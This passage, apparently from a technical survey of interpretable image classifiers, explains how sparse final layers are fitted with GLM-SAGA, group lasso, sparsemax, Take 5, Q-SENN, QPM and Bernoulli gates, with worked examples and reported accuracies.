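The proximal rule printed in the paper is missing a minus sign. It adds the threshold to every weight below +γλα instead of only to those below −γλα, so code that follows it would leave almost no weight at zero. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), a paper on image classifiers that use five features per class, repeats the error.

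### Storing residuals instead of gradients

In its general form, SAGA stores a full gradient for every training image, and for a linear layer each gradient is as large as the weight matrix. With 4,505 concepts, 1,000 classes and ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, the table would hold about 5.8 trillion numbers and take up 23 terabytes at four bytes each. However, the gradient for an image is always its residual multiplied by its concept scores. The scores never change, because the backbone and the concept layer stay frozen, so it is enough to store the residual:

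$$1{,}281{,}167 \text{ images}\times 1{,}000 \text{ classes}\times 4 \text{ bytes}\approx 5.1\text{ GB}.$$

The table shrinks by a factor of 4,505, the number of concepts. Wong and colleagues credit the idea to Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, who introduced SAGA in 2014, and report that the ImageNet table fits easily in a GPU's memory. The concept scores take up about 23 GB, more than the table, but the solver needs only one minibatch of them at a time.

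The *glm_saga* documentation on PyPI describes an option to keep the table on a different device from the model. The package also requires the data loader to return an index with each image so the solver can find that image's row in the table.

The saving means losing a theoretical guarantee. The gradient of the L2 term depends on the current weights and is not a residual times a score, so it can't be stored in the table. Wong and colleagues therefore moved the L2 term into the proximal step, together with L1. The gradient step then uses only the average cross-entropy, which is no longer guaranteed to be strongly convex, that is, to curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. GLM-SAGA adapts a minibatch version of SAGA by Gazagnadou, Gower and Salmon, whose convergence analysis assumes strong convexity, so the analysis no longer strictly applies.

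The cross-entropy of a softmax layer is never strongly convex, because adding the same amount to one concept's weight for every class leaves the predicted probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The L2 term in the penalty still gives the full problem a single best weight matrix, but there is no proof of how fast the solver reaches it. Wong and colleagues found that the solver converged well in practice without much tuning of step sizes or batch sizes, and the package includes tests that compare its output with that of scikit-learn's solvers.

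### Where the path starts, and how λ falls

The path starts at λ_max, the smallest λ at which every weight is zero. Its value follows from the condition for a zero weight in the previous section. With no weights, the biases alone determine the predictions, and the best they can do is give every image the same probabilities, namely each class's share of the training images. Because standardized scores average zero, these constant predictions drop out of the condition, and what remains is

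$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac1\alpha\,\max_{r,\,j}\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_r^{(i)}s_j^{(i)}\Big|=\frac1\alpha\,\max_{r,\,j}\ f_r\,|\bar s_{rj}|,$$

where $f_r$ is class $r$'s share of the training images and $\bar s_{rj}$ is the average score of concept $j$ on them. If a dataset has ten classes of equal size, and the most distinctive concept of any class averages 2.5 on that class's images, then λ_max is 0.1 × 2.5 / 0.99, or about 0.25. With a thousand equal classes and the same average score it would be about 0.0025. A λ from CIFAR-10 therefore says nothing about sparsity on ImageNet, even if the solver and its settings are the same.

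The formula also shows that the penalty favors common classes. Suppose one class makes up half the training images and another makes up 1%. A concept that averages 0.5 on the common class gives a value of 0.25 in the formula, while one that averages 5 on the rare class gives only 0.05, although it is far more distinctive. The rare class therefore gets its first weight only when λ is much smaller.

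This may have happened to De Santis and colleagues on ISIC2018, the skin-lesion dataset whose classes vary greatly in size. Their model learned a richer set of concepts for ordinary moles than for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, and they suggest that the imbalance may be the cause. The GLM-SAGA package accepts a weight for each training image, so a designer could give rare classes more weight.

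The solver fits the layer at 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a log scale from λ_max down to 0.001 · λ_max. Each value is $0.001^{1/99}$, or about 0.933, times the one before, so λ halves roughly every ten steps. By default, the package then adds one more fit with no penalty, which gives the fully dense layer.

Warm starts make fitting 100 layers take less than 100 times as long as fitting one. The solver starts each fit with the weights from the previous λ, which are already close to the best weights for the new λ and so need little adjustment. The package can also reuse the table of residuals from an earlier run, because the residuals depend on λ only through the weights, which haven't changed yet when the new fit starts.

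Another option lowers the step size along the path. The documentation gives two different defaults, no reduction in one place and a factor of 50 in another, so setting it explicitly is safer.

Wong and colleagues informally treat features whose weights become nonzero early as more useful for accuracy, and in their examples these features also looked more closely related to the class. But a weight that becomes nonzero late is weak evidence that its concept is useless, because the concept may nearly duplicate one already in the layer.

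### When to stop at each λ

GLM-SAGA has two stopping rules, both with a default tolerance of 0.0001. The simpler one ends the fit when the weights and biases have almost stopped moving, that is, when

$$\sqrt{\lVert W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_2^2+\lVert b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}\rVert_2^2}\le 0.0001.$$

Wong and colleagues found this sufficient in most cases, and by then the number of nonzero weights had stopped changing. On ImageNet, training progress varies too much between minibatches, so they used a "lookbehind" rule, which ends the fit once the training loss has failed to improve by more than the tolerance for more than five passes over the data. Norrenbrock and colleagues also looked back five passes. According to PyPI, the lookbehind rule is more accurate but usually slower.

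The lookbehind rule monitors only the loss, which is a weakness when the goal is to count weights. The comparison by Tsuruoka and colleagues showed that models with almost the same accuracy can have very different numbers of nonzero weights, so some small weights could still be shrinking toward zero after the loss has leveled off. Variance reduction makes this less likely, but a designer who reports an NEC for a very large layer could check it by running the solver a little longer.

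### Timings

Wong and colleagues compared the two solvers on CIFAR-10, using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 as inputs. Each solver fitted a path of 100 layers with α = 0.99, and GLM-SAGA used minibatches of 512 images.

| Training images | glmnet, minutes | GLM-SAGA, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

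glmnet is the better choice for one or two thousand images, but GLM-SAGA is faster at 3,000. On the full dataset, glmnet took nearly 13 hours and GLM-SAGA took about half an hour.

The two algorithms ran on different hardware. glmnet ran on a six-core Intel Core i7 processor, while GLM-SAGA ran on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and used only 10–20% of its capacity. A faster processor would divide all of glmnet's times by about the same factor, so how the times grow with the number of images is better evidence about the algorithms than any single row. From 5,000 to 50,000 images, glmnet's time rose 13-fold and GLM-SAGA's rose by half. A pass over 50,000 images has ten times as many minibatches as a pass over 5,000, so GLM-SAGA must have needed far fewer passes to converge on the larger set.

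Coordinate descent solvers have also improved since 2021. In *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net Penalized Regression*, Yang and Hastie (2024) present adelie, a package that updates blocks of weights together, and report that it runs 3 to 10 times faster than the next fastest package. Their benchmarks are on other problems, but even a tenfold speedup would only reduce glmnet's 776 minutes to 78, still more than twice GLM-SAGA's time.

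General-purpose optimizers from neural network libraries are impractical for fitting a full path. They handle the kink in the L1 penalty poorly and have to lower their step size gradually to converge. Wong and colleagues cite experiments by Salman and colleagues that took about four hours for a single λ on the same CIFAR-10 problem. At that rate, 100 separate fits would take more than two weeks. GLM-SAGA fitted the full path for ImageNet, with a million images and 2,048 features, in about six hours.

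### Choosing a layer from the path

A finished path contains about 100 layers, and the designer must choose one. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images for validation and chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was no more than 5% below the best on the path. They call this threshold illustrative and expect others to change it. The rule limits the loss of accuracy but not the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input images, it gave about 39 features per ImageNet class, many more than most people would want to read.

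Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose λ for each label-free model so that the layer had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, a range in which they found the decisions interpretable and the accuracy still good. They did the same for their comparison models without concepts, so the accuracies they compare come from layers with about the same number of nonzero weights.

The rule works only if λ is chosen separately for each new model. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) reused the label-free models' α and λ for a model with different concept scores and more concepts (on CUB, for example, 370 instead of 211). Because λ_max depends on the scores, the same λ can fall at a different point on the new path, so the new layers may fall outside the label-free models' range of 25 to 35 weights per class.

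A range of ten weights per class is too wide when the target is as low as five. Srivastava and colleagues fit a shorter path for their VLG-CBM models, with 50 values of λ from λ_max down to λ_max/500. They take the layer whose NEC is closest to the target, then set its smallest weights to zero one at a time until the NEC matches the target. This last step is necessary because each λ is about 0.88 times the previous one, and the NEC can pass the target between two consecutive values.

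The procedure removes the smallest weights in the whole matrix, whichever class they belong to. In an invented layer with two classes and a target NEC of 2, the nearest layer on the path might have these weights:

| Class | Weights on the path | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 |
| B | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 |

Five weights over two classes give an NEC of 2.5. Removing the smallest weight lowers the NEC to 2 and leaves class A with three concepts and class B with one. Uneven splits like this are one reason why models with an NEC of exactly 5 can have classes with more than five weights. Pruning can't raise the NEC, so if the closest layer has an NEC of 4.9, reaching exactly 5 means starting from a denser layer on the path.

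A pruned layer is no longer the best layer for any λ, because the remaining weights aren't refit after the others are removed. That should matter little if pruning removes only a few tiny weights to reach a sparsity between two points on the path. It matters more when pruning removes many weights, as it did for the dense ImageNet layer in the previous section.

Norrenbrock and colleagues pruned to an exact count a year before VLG-CBM. They took the densest layer on the path with at most ten weights per class on average and reduced that average to five, which can remove half of the weights. But they then trained the rest of the network further with the pruned layer in place, and found that after this training the removed weights would not have improved test accuracy.

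A comparison of two sets of concepts should fix the count, exactly if possible. The rule based on accuracy suits someone deploying a single model who wants the shortest explanations that the accuracy requirement allows. Fixing the count also works with measures other than NEC. De Santis and colleagues tune λ to reach a target NCC, which takes more work because NCC has to be measured on images at each λ.

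### Models that still use the solver

GLM-SAGA remained in use in 2025 and 2026, in otherwise different models. The model by Benou and Riklin Raviv scores each concept at many locations in an image to show where it found the concept, then averages these maps into one score per concept before the sparse layer. Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) use the solver in *CI-CBM*, a model that learns new classes in phases without keeping the old images. In each new phase they train the sparse layer on real concept scores for the new classes and artificial ones for the old. To make the artificial scores, they shift the embeddings of a similar new class to the old class's average and pass them through the concept layer.

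De Santis and colleagues use GLM-SAGA with the same α of 0.99 as Wong and colleagues. On an NVIDIA H200, a much newer GPU than the one used for the 2021 timings, each training stage took 5 to 10 hours on ImageNet and 5 to 20 minutes on the two smaller datasets. Labeling images for the concept layer with GPT-4.1 took about two minutes and cost about $0.14 per concept. For the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, this adds up to about $370 and, if the requests run one after another, about 88 hours. Even an instant solver would save only a small part of the total time, which suggests why there has been little pressure to replace GLM-SAGA.

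## Group penalties, generated weights and refitting

As in the label-free models, an elastic-net layer can give every class a short list of concepts and still use most of its vocabulary. The L1 term penalizes a weight equally whether or not other classes already use its concept, so the penalty doesn't favor sharing concepts across classes. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the journal version of their 2024 preprint, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) found that typically about 90% of the available concepts affect at least one class score on a given image.

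That figure is too high for two of the three VLG-CBM models that they trained to an NEC of 5, but the counts are still large:

| Dataset | Nonzero weights at NEC 5 | Concepts in use | Vocabulary | Classes per concept in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 3,019 | 4,300 | 1.7 |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 1,383 | 2,186 | 1.3 |
| CUB | 1,000 | 662 | 671 | 1.5 |

The last column is the number of weights divided by the number of concepts in use. A typical concept is used for only one or two classes, so five concepts per class add up to hundreds or thousands of concepts for someone to check.

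### Switching concepts off for one image

Schrodi and colleagues keep the vocabulary and limit how much of it a single image can use. Their concepts start out without names. They factor the backbone's embeddings of training images into a set of concept vectors, and score an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and each vector. A gate then sets most of the normalized scores to zero before they reach the sparse final layer. They tried three gates, each with a learned offset $o_j$ for every concept:

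- The ReLU gate outputs $\max(0, s_j - o_j)$, and training adds an elastic-net penalty on these outputs.
- The JumpReLU gate outputs $s_j$ unchanged if it is above $o_j$ and zero otherwise. Its penalty is the number of nonzero outputs.
- The TopK gate subtracts the offsets and keeps the $k$ largest results. It needs no penalty because $k$ sets the count directly.

For a score of 1.4 and an offset of 1.0, the ReLU gate outputs 0.4 and the JumpReLU gate outputs 1.4. The ReLU gate therefore shrinks the scores it keeps, much as an L1 penalty shrinks weights. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so training has to use an artificial slope near the threshold. All three gates are deterministic, unlike the random gates of Panousis and colleagues.

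Each cell below gives the average number of active concepts per image, followed by test accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 3,000; 79.80% | 200; 75.15% | 1,825; 52.41% |
| ReLU | 47.8; 79.07% | 61.0; 74.61% | 162.4; 50.86% |
| JumpReLU | 42.8; 79.49% | 62.3; 74.57% | 166.2; 51.24% |
| TopK | 42.0; 79.32% | 64.2; 74.96% | 162.0; 51.20% |

On ImageNet, switching off more than 98% of the concepts lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Accuracy falls more on Places365, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, even though the gates there leave about four times as many concepts on.

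These counts replace the ones in the preprint, where Schrodi and colleagues reported 21 active concepts per ImageNet image for the ReLU gate. On Places365 the preprint gave 51 active concepts and the journal version gives 162, with the same accuracy and listed settings. The difference probably comes from how they counted active concepts.

The drop from 3,000 concepts to 42 also overstates how much shorter an explanation gets. Schrodi and colleagues measured how many concepts cover 95% of the absolute contribution to the predicted class's score, which is NCC restricted to that class:

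| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 8.8 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| ReLU | 3.8 | 4.7 | 15.7 |
| JumpReLU | 5.1 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| TopK | 5.0 | 5.3 | 24.7 |

The sparse weights had already reduced the ImageNet explanation to about nine concepts. The gates remove roughly half of those, but hardly any on CUB. The larger count matters when explaining why the model preferred one class over another, because a concept with no weight for zebra can still change the prediction by raising the score for horse.

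The gates don't reduce the work of naming or checking the vocabulary, because different images switch on different concepts and all 3,000 still need review.

### Removing a concept for every class

A concept leaves the model permanently only if its whole column of $W$ is zero. The group lasso penalizes columns:

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2,\qquad \lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{r=1}^{C}W_{rj}^2}.$$

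Suppose four classes each have one weight of 0.1. If all four weights are on the same concept, the group penalty's sum is $\sqrt{4\times 0.01}=0.2$. If they are on four different concepts, it is 0.4. The L1 sum is 0.4 in both cases, so only the group penalty favors sharing a concept.

The norm in this penalty is not squared, and that is why it can produce exact zeros. Take the simplified setting from the section on the elastic net, with squared error and uncorrelated standardized concepts, so that each column has its own separate problem. If $z$ is the column without a penalty and $\mu$ is the threshold, the best column $w$ minimizes

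$$\tfrac12\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

If $w$ is not zero, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w-z+\mu\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\Big(1+\frac{\mu}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\Big)w.$$

The two columns therefore point in the same direction, and comparing their lengths gives $\lVert z\rVert_2=\lVert w\rVert_2+\mu$. That is possible only if $z$ is longer than $\mu$. For any shorter $z$ the minimum is at the kink, where every entry is zero. Both cases fit into one formula, the block soft-threshold rule:

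$$w=\max\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\lVert z\rVert_2},\ 0\Big)\,z.$$

Suppose a concept has unpenalized weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 for three classes, so its weight column has length 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the concept for all three classes.

| Threshold | Element-wise L1 | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.10, 0.20, 0) | (0.18, 0.24, 0) |
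| 0.35 | (0, 0.05, 0) | (0.09, 0.12, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The third class has a zero weight at the lower thresholds only because its weight started at zero. If it had started at 0.01, the group rule with a threshold of 0.2 would have shrunk it to 0.006. A group penalty alone therefore shortens the vocabulary but leaves each class with a long list of concepts, because every surviving concept normally keeps a nonzero weight for every class.

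The sparse group lasso combines both penalties to shorten both. In the form that Vincent and Hansen (2012), in *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification*, used for problems with many classes, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Big[(1-\rho)\sqrt{C}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2+\rho\lVert W\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the share of L1. (They call this share α, but it is different from the α of the elastic net.) In the simplified setting, the solution applies the ordinary soft-threshold rule to each weight and then the block rule to what remains of the column. With both thresholds at 0.1, a column of (0.30, 0.40, 0.05) first becomes (0.20, 0.30, 0) and then about (0.14, 0.22, 0). The concept stays for two classes and drops out of the third. A column of (0.12, 0.05, 0.15) becomes (0.02, 0, 0.05) after the first step, which is too short to survive the second, so the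 concept disappears entirely.

Vincent and Hansen compared the penalties on three classification tasks. The largest used 10,000 text features to identify which of 50 authors wrote an Amazon review. L1 alone had an error rate of about 40%, while the group lasso had less than 20% and used about 1,000 features. But each of those features normally has a nonzero weight for all 50 authors, so the list for one author has about 1,000 entries. For a task with 18 tissue types, they suggested an L1 share of 0.25 as a compromise, because it kept the error low with fewer nonzero weights than the group lasso.

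In their simulations, L1 did best when most features had the same average in nearly all classes, and the group lasso did best when features differed among all the classes. Human-annotated bird attributes such as beak shape are fairly close to the second case. A vocabulary that GPT-3 wrote class by class is closer to the first, since a phrase such as "telephone handset" is useful for only a few classes, so a group penalty would probably help less there.

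There is little evidence from concept bottleneck models themselves. Schrodi and colleagues argue against removing whole columns because accuracy in their models rose with the number of available concepts. This is a reason to expect a group penalty to reduce accuracy somewhat, but they did not test one.

The closest test comes from *Take 5*, whose inputs are unnamed backbone features. Norrenbrock and colleagues use a group version of GLM-SAGA to choose 50 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. They lower λ until one new feature gets a nonzero column, add it to the selection and start again. A modified block rule sets all other unselected columns to zero, so each round adds exactly one feature. They use the group penalty only to select features, then fit the final layer on those 50 with ordinary GLM-SAGA (α = 0.99).

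### Generating the weights from concept names

With any of these penalties, each weight in $W$ is fitted separately, so a new concept has no weights until someone refits the layer. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* instead computes the weights with a hypernetwork, a small three-layer network whose outputs are the weights of another model. The hypernetwork takes CLIP's text embedding of a concept and returns one weight per class. Running it on every concept fills in $W$, and a user can replace the whole vocabulary without changing the hypernetwork.

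The generated weights are dense, so a step called sparsemax makes them sparse. For each class, it subtracts a threshold $\xi$ from all the weights and sets negative results to zero. This resembles the soft-threshold rule for positive weights, but sparsemax chooses $\xi$ so that the surviving weights add up to a fixed total $\tau$, the temperature. With the generated weights sorted from largest to smallest as $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(M)}$, the calculation is

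$$k=\max\Big\{m:\ \tau+m\,v_{(m)}>\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_{(i)}\Big\},\qquad \xi=\frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_{(i)}-\tau\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts that survive for the class.

Suppose the generated weights for a class are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. With τ = 1, three concepts keep nonzero weights, ξ is about 0.033, and the weights become 0.467, 0.367, 0.167 and 0. With τ = 0.2, two concepts keep nonzero weights, ξ is 0.35, and the weights become 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0. A lower temperature τ therefore gives fewer concepts. The paper's main text states the opposite, but its algorithm and training schedule are consistent with the example.

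Training multiplies the temperature by a constant below 1 until the NEC falls below a target, such as 30, then adjusts the temperature by gradient descent. The sparsity therefore depends heavily on this schedule.

Sparsemax never outputs a negative weight, so a concept can count against a class only when its score is below its training average. It also treats each class separately, so it does nothing to make classes share concepts.

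The paper compares the full method with two variants. One replaces sparsemax with hard truncation, keeping the 30 most effective concepts, and the other keeps sparsemax but fixes the temperature. These are the accuracies with the concepts used in training:

| Dataset | ResNet-50: truncation | ResNet-50: fixed τ | ResNet-50: learned τ | ViT-L/14: truncation | ViT-L/14: fixed τ | ViT-L/14: learned τ |
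|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.17 | 81.27 | 85.59 | 97.27 | 89.05 | 97.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.01 | 49.80 | 64.77 | 65.15 | 62.42 | 83.63 |
| CUB | 50.95 | 29.45 | 63.92 | 68.15 | 40.00 | 80.52 |
| Places365 | 49.85 | 33.95 | 49.13 | 50.37 | 34.97 | 51.39 |
| ImageNet | 61.50 | 39.60 | 66.34 | 75.22 | 49.13 | 80.62 |

Truncation does slightly better in two of the ten cases and worse by more than 10 points in four. If truncation was applied only after training, the weights could not adapt to it, which could explain much of the gap. Sparsemax with a fixed temperature does worse than truncation in nine of the ten cases, so most of the benefit depends on adjusting the temperature.

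When the experimenters replaced all the concepts with ones written by the language model DeepSeek-V3, without further training, ImageNet accuracy with the ResNet-50 fell from 66.34% to 29.23%. Accuracy with truncation fell to 17.79%. The full method adapted to the new concepts after one epoch of fine-tuning, which a user who swaps the vocabulary should expect to need.

### Refitting the features to a fixed budget

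The methods so far fit the final layer to the backbone as it is, but *Take 5* also adapts the backbone to the final layer. After pruning the layer to an average of five weights per class, Norrenbrock and colleagues freeze it and train the rest of the network for another 40 epochs, so that the features adapt to the remaining connections. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies before and after this step, including on three more datasets of similar-looking classes: FGVC-Aircraft (100 classes), Stanford Cars (196 classes) and NABirds (555 classes).

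| Dataset | Dense layer | 2,048 features available: before | After | 50 features available: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| NABirds | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 44.8 | 72.8 |

On ImageNet, refitting recovers 14.5 points with all the features available and 28 points with only 50. Five weights per class are evidently enough for good accuracy if the features suit such a sparse layer. The dense result comes from the original pretrained network, which didn't get the 40 extra epochs, so the 76.7% isn't evidence that a sparse layer beats a dense one. On NABirds, refitting with a DenseNet-121 backbone and all features available lowered average accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6%, and results varied widely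 between runs.

Part of the accuracy loss before refitting comes from shrinkage. Norrenbrock and colleagues took a layer with at most five weights per class directly from the GLM-SAGA path, and it reached 58.0% on ImageNet. Pruning a layer with up to ten weights per class down to five gave the 62.2% in the table. The denser layer was trained with a smaller λ, so its large weights shrank less, which probably explains most of the difference.

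A model with named concepts can't copy this procedure unchanged, because if the backbone changes to suit the final layer, the score labeled "striped" may stop tracking stripes. Such a model can safely refit only the surviving weights, so the "before" columns are the better guide to how much accuracy it would lose with a small vocabulary. In those columns, going from 2,048 features to 50 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on CUB and 17.4 on ImageNet. Fifty features is very few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however, and a group penalty that left several hundred concepts would presumably reduce accuracy much less.

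Two successors to *Take 5* also simplify the weights. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) restricts each weight to zero or a single shared size, positive or negative. The method starts from the least penalized layer on the path, keeps the largest weights, averaging five per class, and replaces each with their average size while preserving its sign. For example, surviving weights of 0.9, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4 become 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. The method then refits the features, computes a new layer for them, and repeats the cycle several times.

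Equal weights make it harder for a feature to become a detector for a single class. If two classes have the same positive weight on a feature, a higher value raises both scores equally, so the feature can't separate the two classes. On CUB, the most important feature accounted for 30% of the total absolute contribution to the predicted class, compared with 47% when the weights could take any value.

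Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested Q-SENN on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background in the training images but not in the test images. Q-SENN reached 67.3%, against 39.4% for a dense layer and 64.1% for *Take 5*. Its advantage over *Take 5* came from the repeated cycles, since accuracy was 63.9% without them. With the cycles but without the equal weights, accuracy was 70.0%, so the equal weights reduced accuracy on this dataset.

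Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, go further and give every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1 and no bias. They choose the features and the assignments together by solving

$$\max_{v,\,B}\ \sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{j}A_{rj}B_{rj}v_j\;-\;v^{\top}Rv\;+\;h^{\top}v.$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if the model uses feature $j$, and $B_{rj}$ is 1 if class $r$ uses it. $A_{rj}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and membership in class $r$, $R$ contains the similarities between features, and $h$ favors features that respond to a small region of the image. The constraints allow 50 features in total and exactly five per class, and no two classes may have the same five. Fifty features give more than two million possible sets of five, far more than the number of classes in ImageNet.

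The exact problem is too large to solve, so they solve a relaxed version and add constraints where a solution breaks them. This takes under 4 hours for the smaller datasets and about 11 hours for ImageNet, and Norrenbrock and colleagues estimate that the result is within 1% of the best possible objective. Their comparison uses a ResNet-50 throughout:

| Model | CUB: features in use | CUB: accuracy | ImageNet: features in use | ImageNet: accuracy |
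|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 86.6 | 2,048 | 76.1 |
| GLM-SAGA, five per class | 809 | 78.0 | 1,627 | 58.0 |
| *Take 5* | 50 | 84.5 | 50 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 84.7 | 50 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 85.1 | 50 | 74.2 |

GLM-SAGA is the only sparse method here that leaves the features unchanged, so its low accuracy is stronger evidence about refitting than about how to choose 50 features. The three methods that refit differ little in accuracy. QPM's advantage grows with tighter feature limits, reaching 1.5 points on CUB with 20 features. QPM also gives every class the same number of features, which makes classes easy to compare. In one model, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that did not show the head.

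None of these features has a name when training ends. For Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues tried to name them by using CLIP to find which of CUB's 312 attributes best matched the images that activated each feature. They then used human annotations to rank all the attributes by how well they fit each feature. CLIP's choice ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random choice. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colors, it ranked between second and third on average. Some features may match no annotated attribute at all, which would make these averages understate how well the method works. Even so, a name assigned this way is a guess about what the feature detects, and someone should check it against images before relying on it in an explanation.

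## Bernoulli gates and sparsity priors

Every penalty on $W$ in the previous sections has a second reading as a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before training. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the training data, then minimizing the loss plus a penalty $r(W)$ gives the most probable weights under a prior proportional to $e^{-r(W)}$, as Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020) explain in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*. Cross-entropy summed over the images is such a loss. The elastic net averages it over $N$ images, so the matching prior needs a factor of $N$. For pure L1, the prior on each weight is the Laplace distribution

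$$p(w)=\frac{N\lambda}{2}\,e^{-N\lambda|w|},$$

which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. With CUB's roughly 6,000 training images and λ = 0.001, the average absolute weight under this prior is about 0.17.

The Laplace distribution is continuous, so it assigns no probability to a weight being exactly zero. An L1 layer has zeros only because the solver returns the single most probable set of weights. Averaging over all plausible sets would leave no weight at exactly zero.

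Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide distribution (the slab). This separates selection from shrinkage, because a nonzero weight can be large with little penalty. But computation is difficult, because with 211 concepts each class has 2²¹¹ possible sets of nonzero weights. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) cites this combinatorial search as the reason to prefer a continuous alternative, the horseshoe.

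Under the horseshoe prior, each weight comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is itself drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The resulting density is infinite at zero and has very heavy tails, so the prior shrinks small weights strongly and leaves large ones almost unchanged, whereas L1 shrinks both by the same amount. Horseshoe weights are never exactly zero, so computing the NEC requires choosing a cutoff below which a weight counts as zero.

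No concept bottleneck model seems to have used either prior on $W$. The published work on neural networks mostly concerns hidden layers, and *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (2018) rules out a sparsity prior on the output layer because the task fixes the number of outputs. That reason applies to a prior that removes whole output units (here, classes), but not to one on single weights or on a concept's column. A prior that selects without much shrinkage seems worth trying, given how much shrinkage can reduce accuracy.

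### How the gates work

Panousis and colleagues put their prior on the concepts' activity for each image and leave the weights alone. Their Concept Discovery Model starts from the CLIP similarities $s_j$ between an image and each concept, without standardizing them. A second linear map, with one learned vector $v_j$ per concept, turns the image embedding $e$ into a probability for each gate:

$$q_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v_j\cdot e}},\qquad z_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(q_j),\qquad y=W(z\odot s).$$

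The symbol ⊙ means that each similarity is multiplied by its own gate, which is 0 or 1. A concept with similarity 0.25 and weight 8 adds 2.0 to the class score if its gate is on and nothing if it is off. (The deterministic gates of Schrodi and colleagues, by contrast, depend only on the concept's own score.)

Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a term that pulls every gate toward a small prior probability π of being on:

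$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(y^{(i)},c_i\big)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_j^{(i)}\,\|\,\pi\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=q\ln\frac{q}{\pi}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\pi}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $q=\pi$ and grows as the two probabilities move apart. The paper prints a minus sign in front of β, but minimizing that expression would push the gates away from the prior. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026), a later application, has a plus sign.

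Panousis and colleagues set both π and β to 0.0001. The costs, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), are then:

| Gate probability | KL for one gate | β × KL for 4,505 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 9.21 | 4.15 |

If all 4,505 ImageNet gates start near 0.5, they add about 1.8 to the loss on each image. For comparison, a uniform guess among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9.

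A random 0 or 1 has no slope with respect to $q_j$, so gradient descent can't train the gates directly. During training, Panousis and colleagues replace each gate with a continuous value:

$$\hat z_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{0.1}\Big[\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}+\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),\qquad u\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

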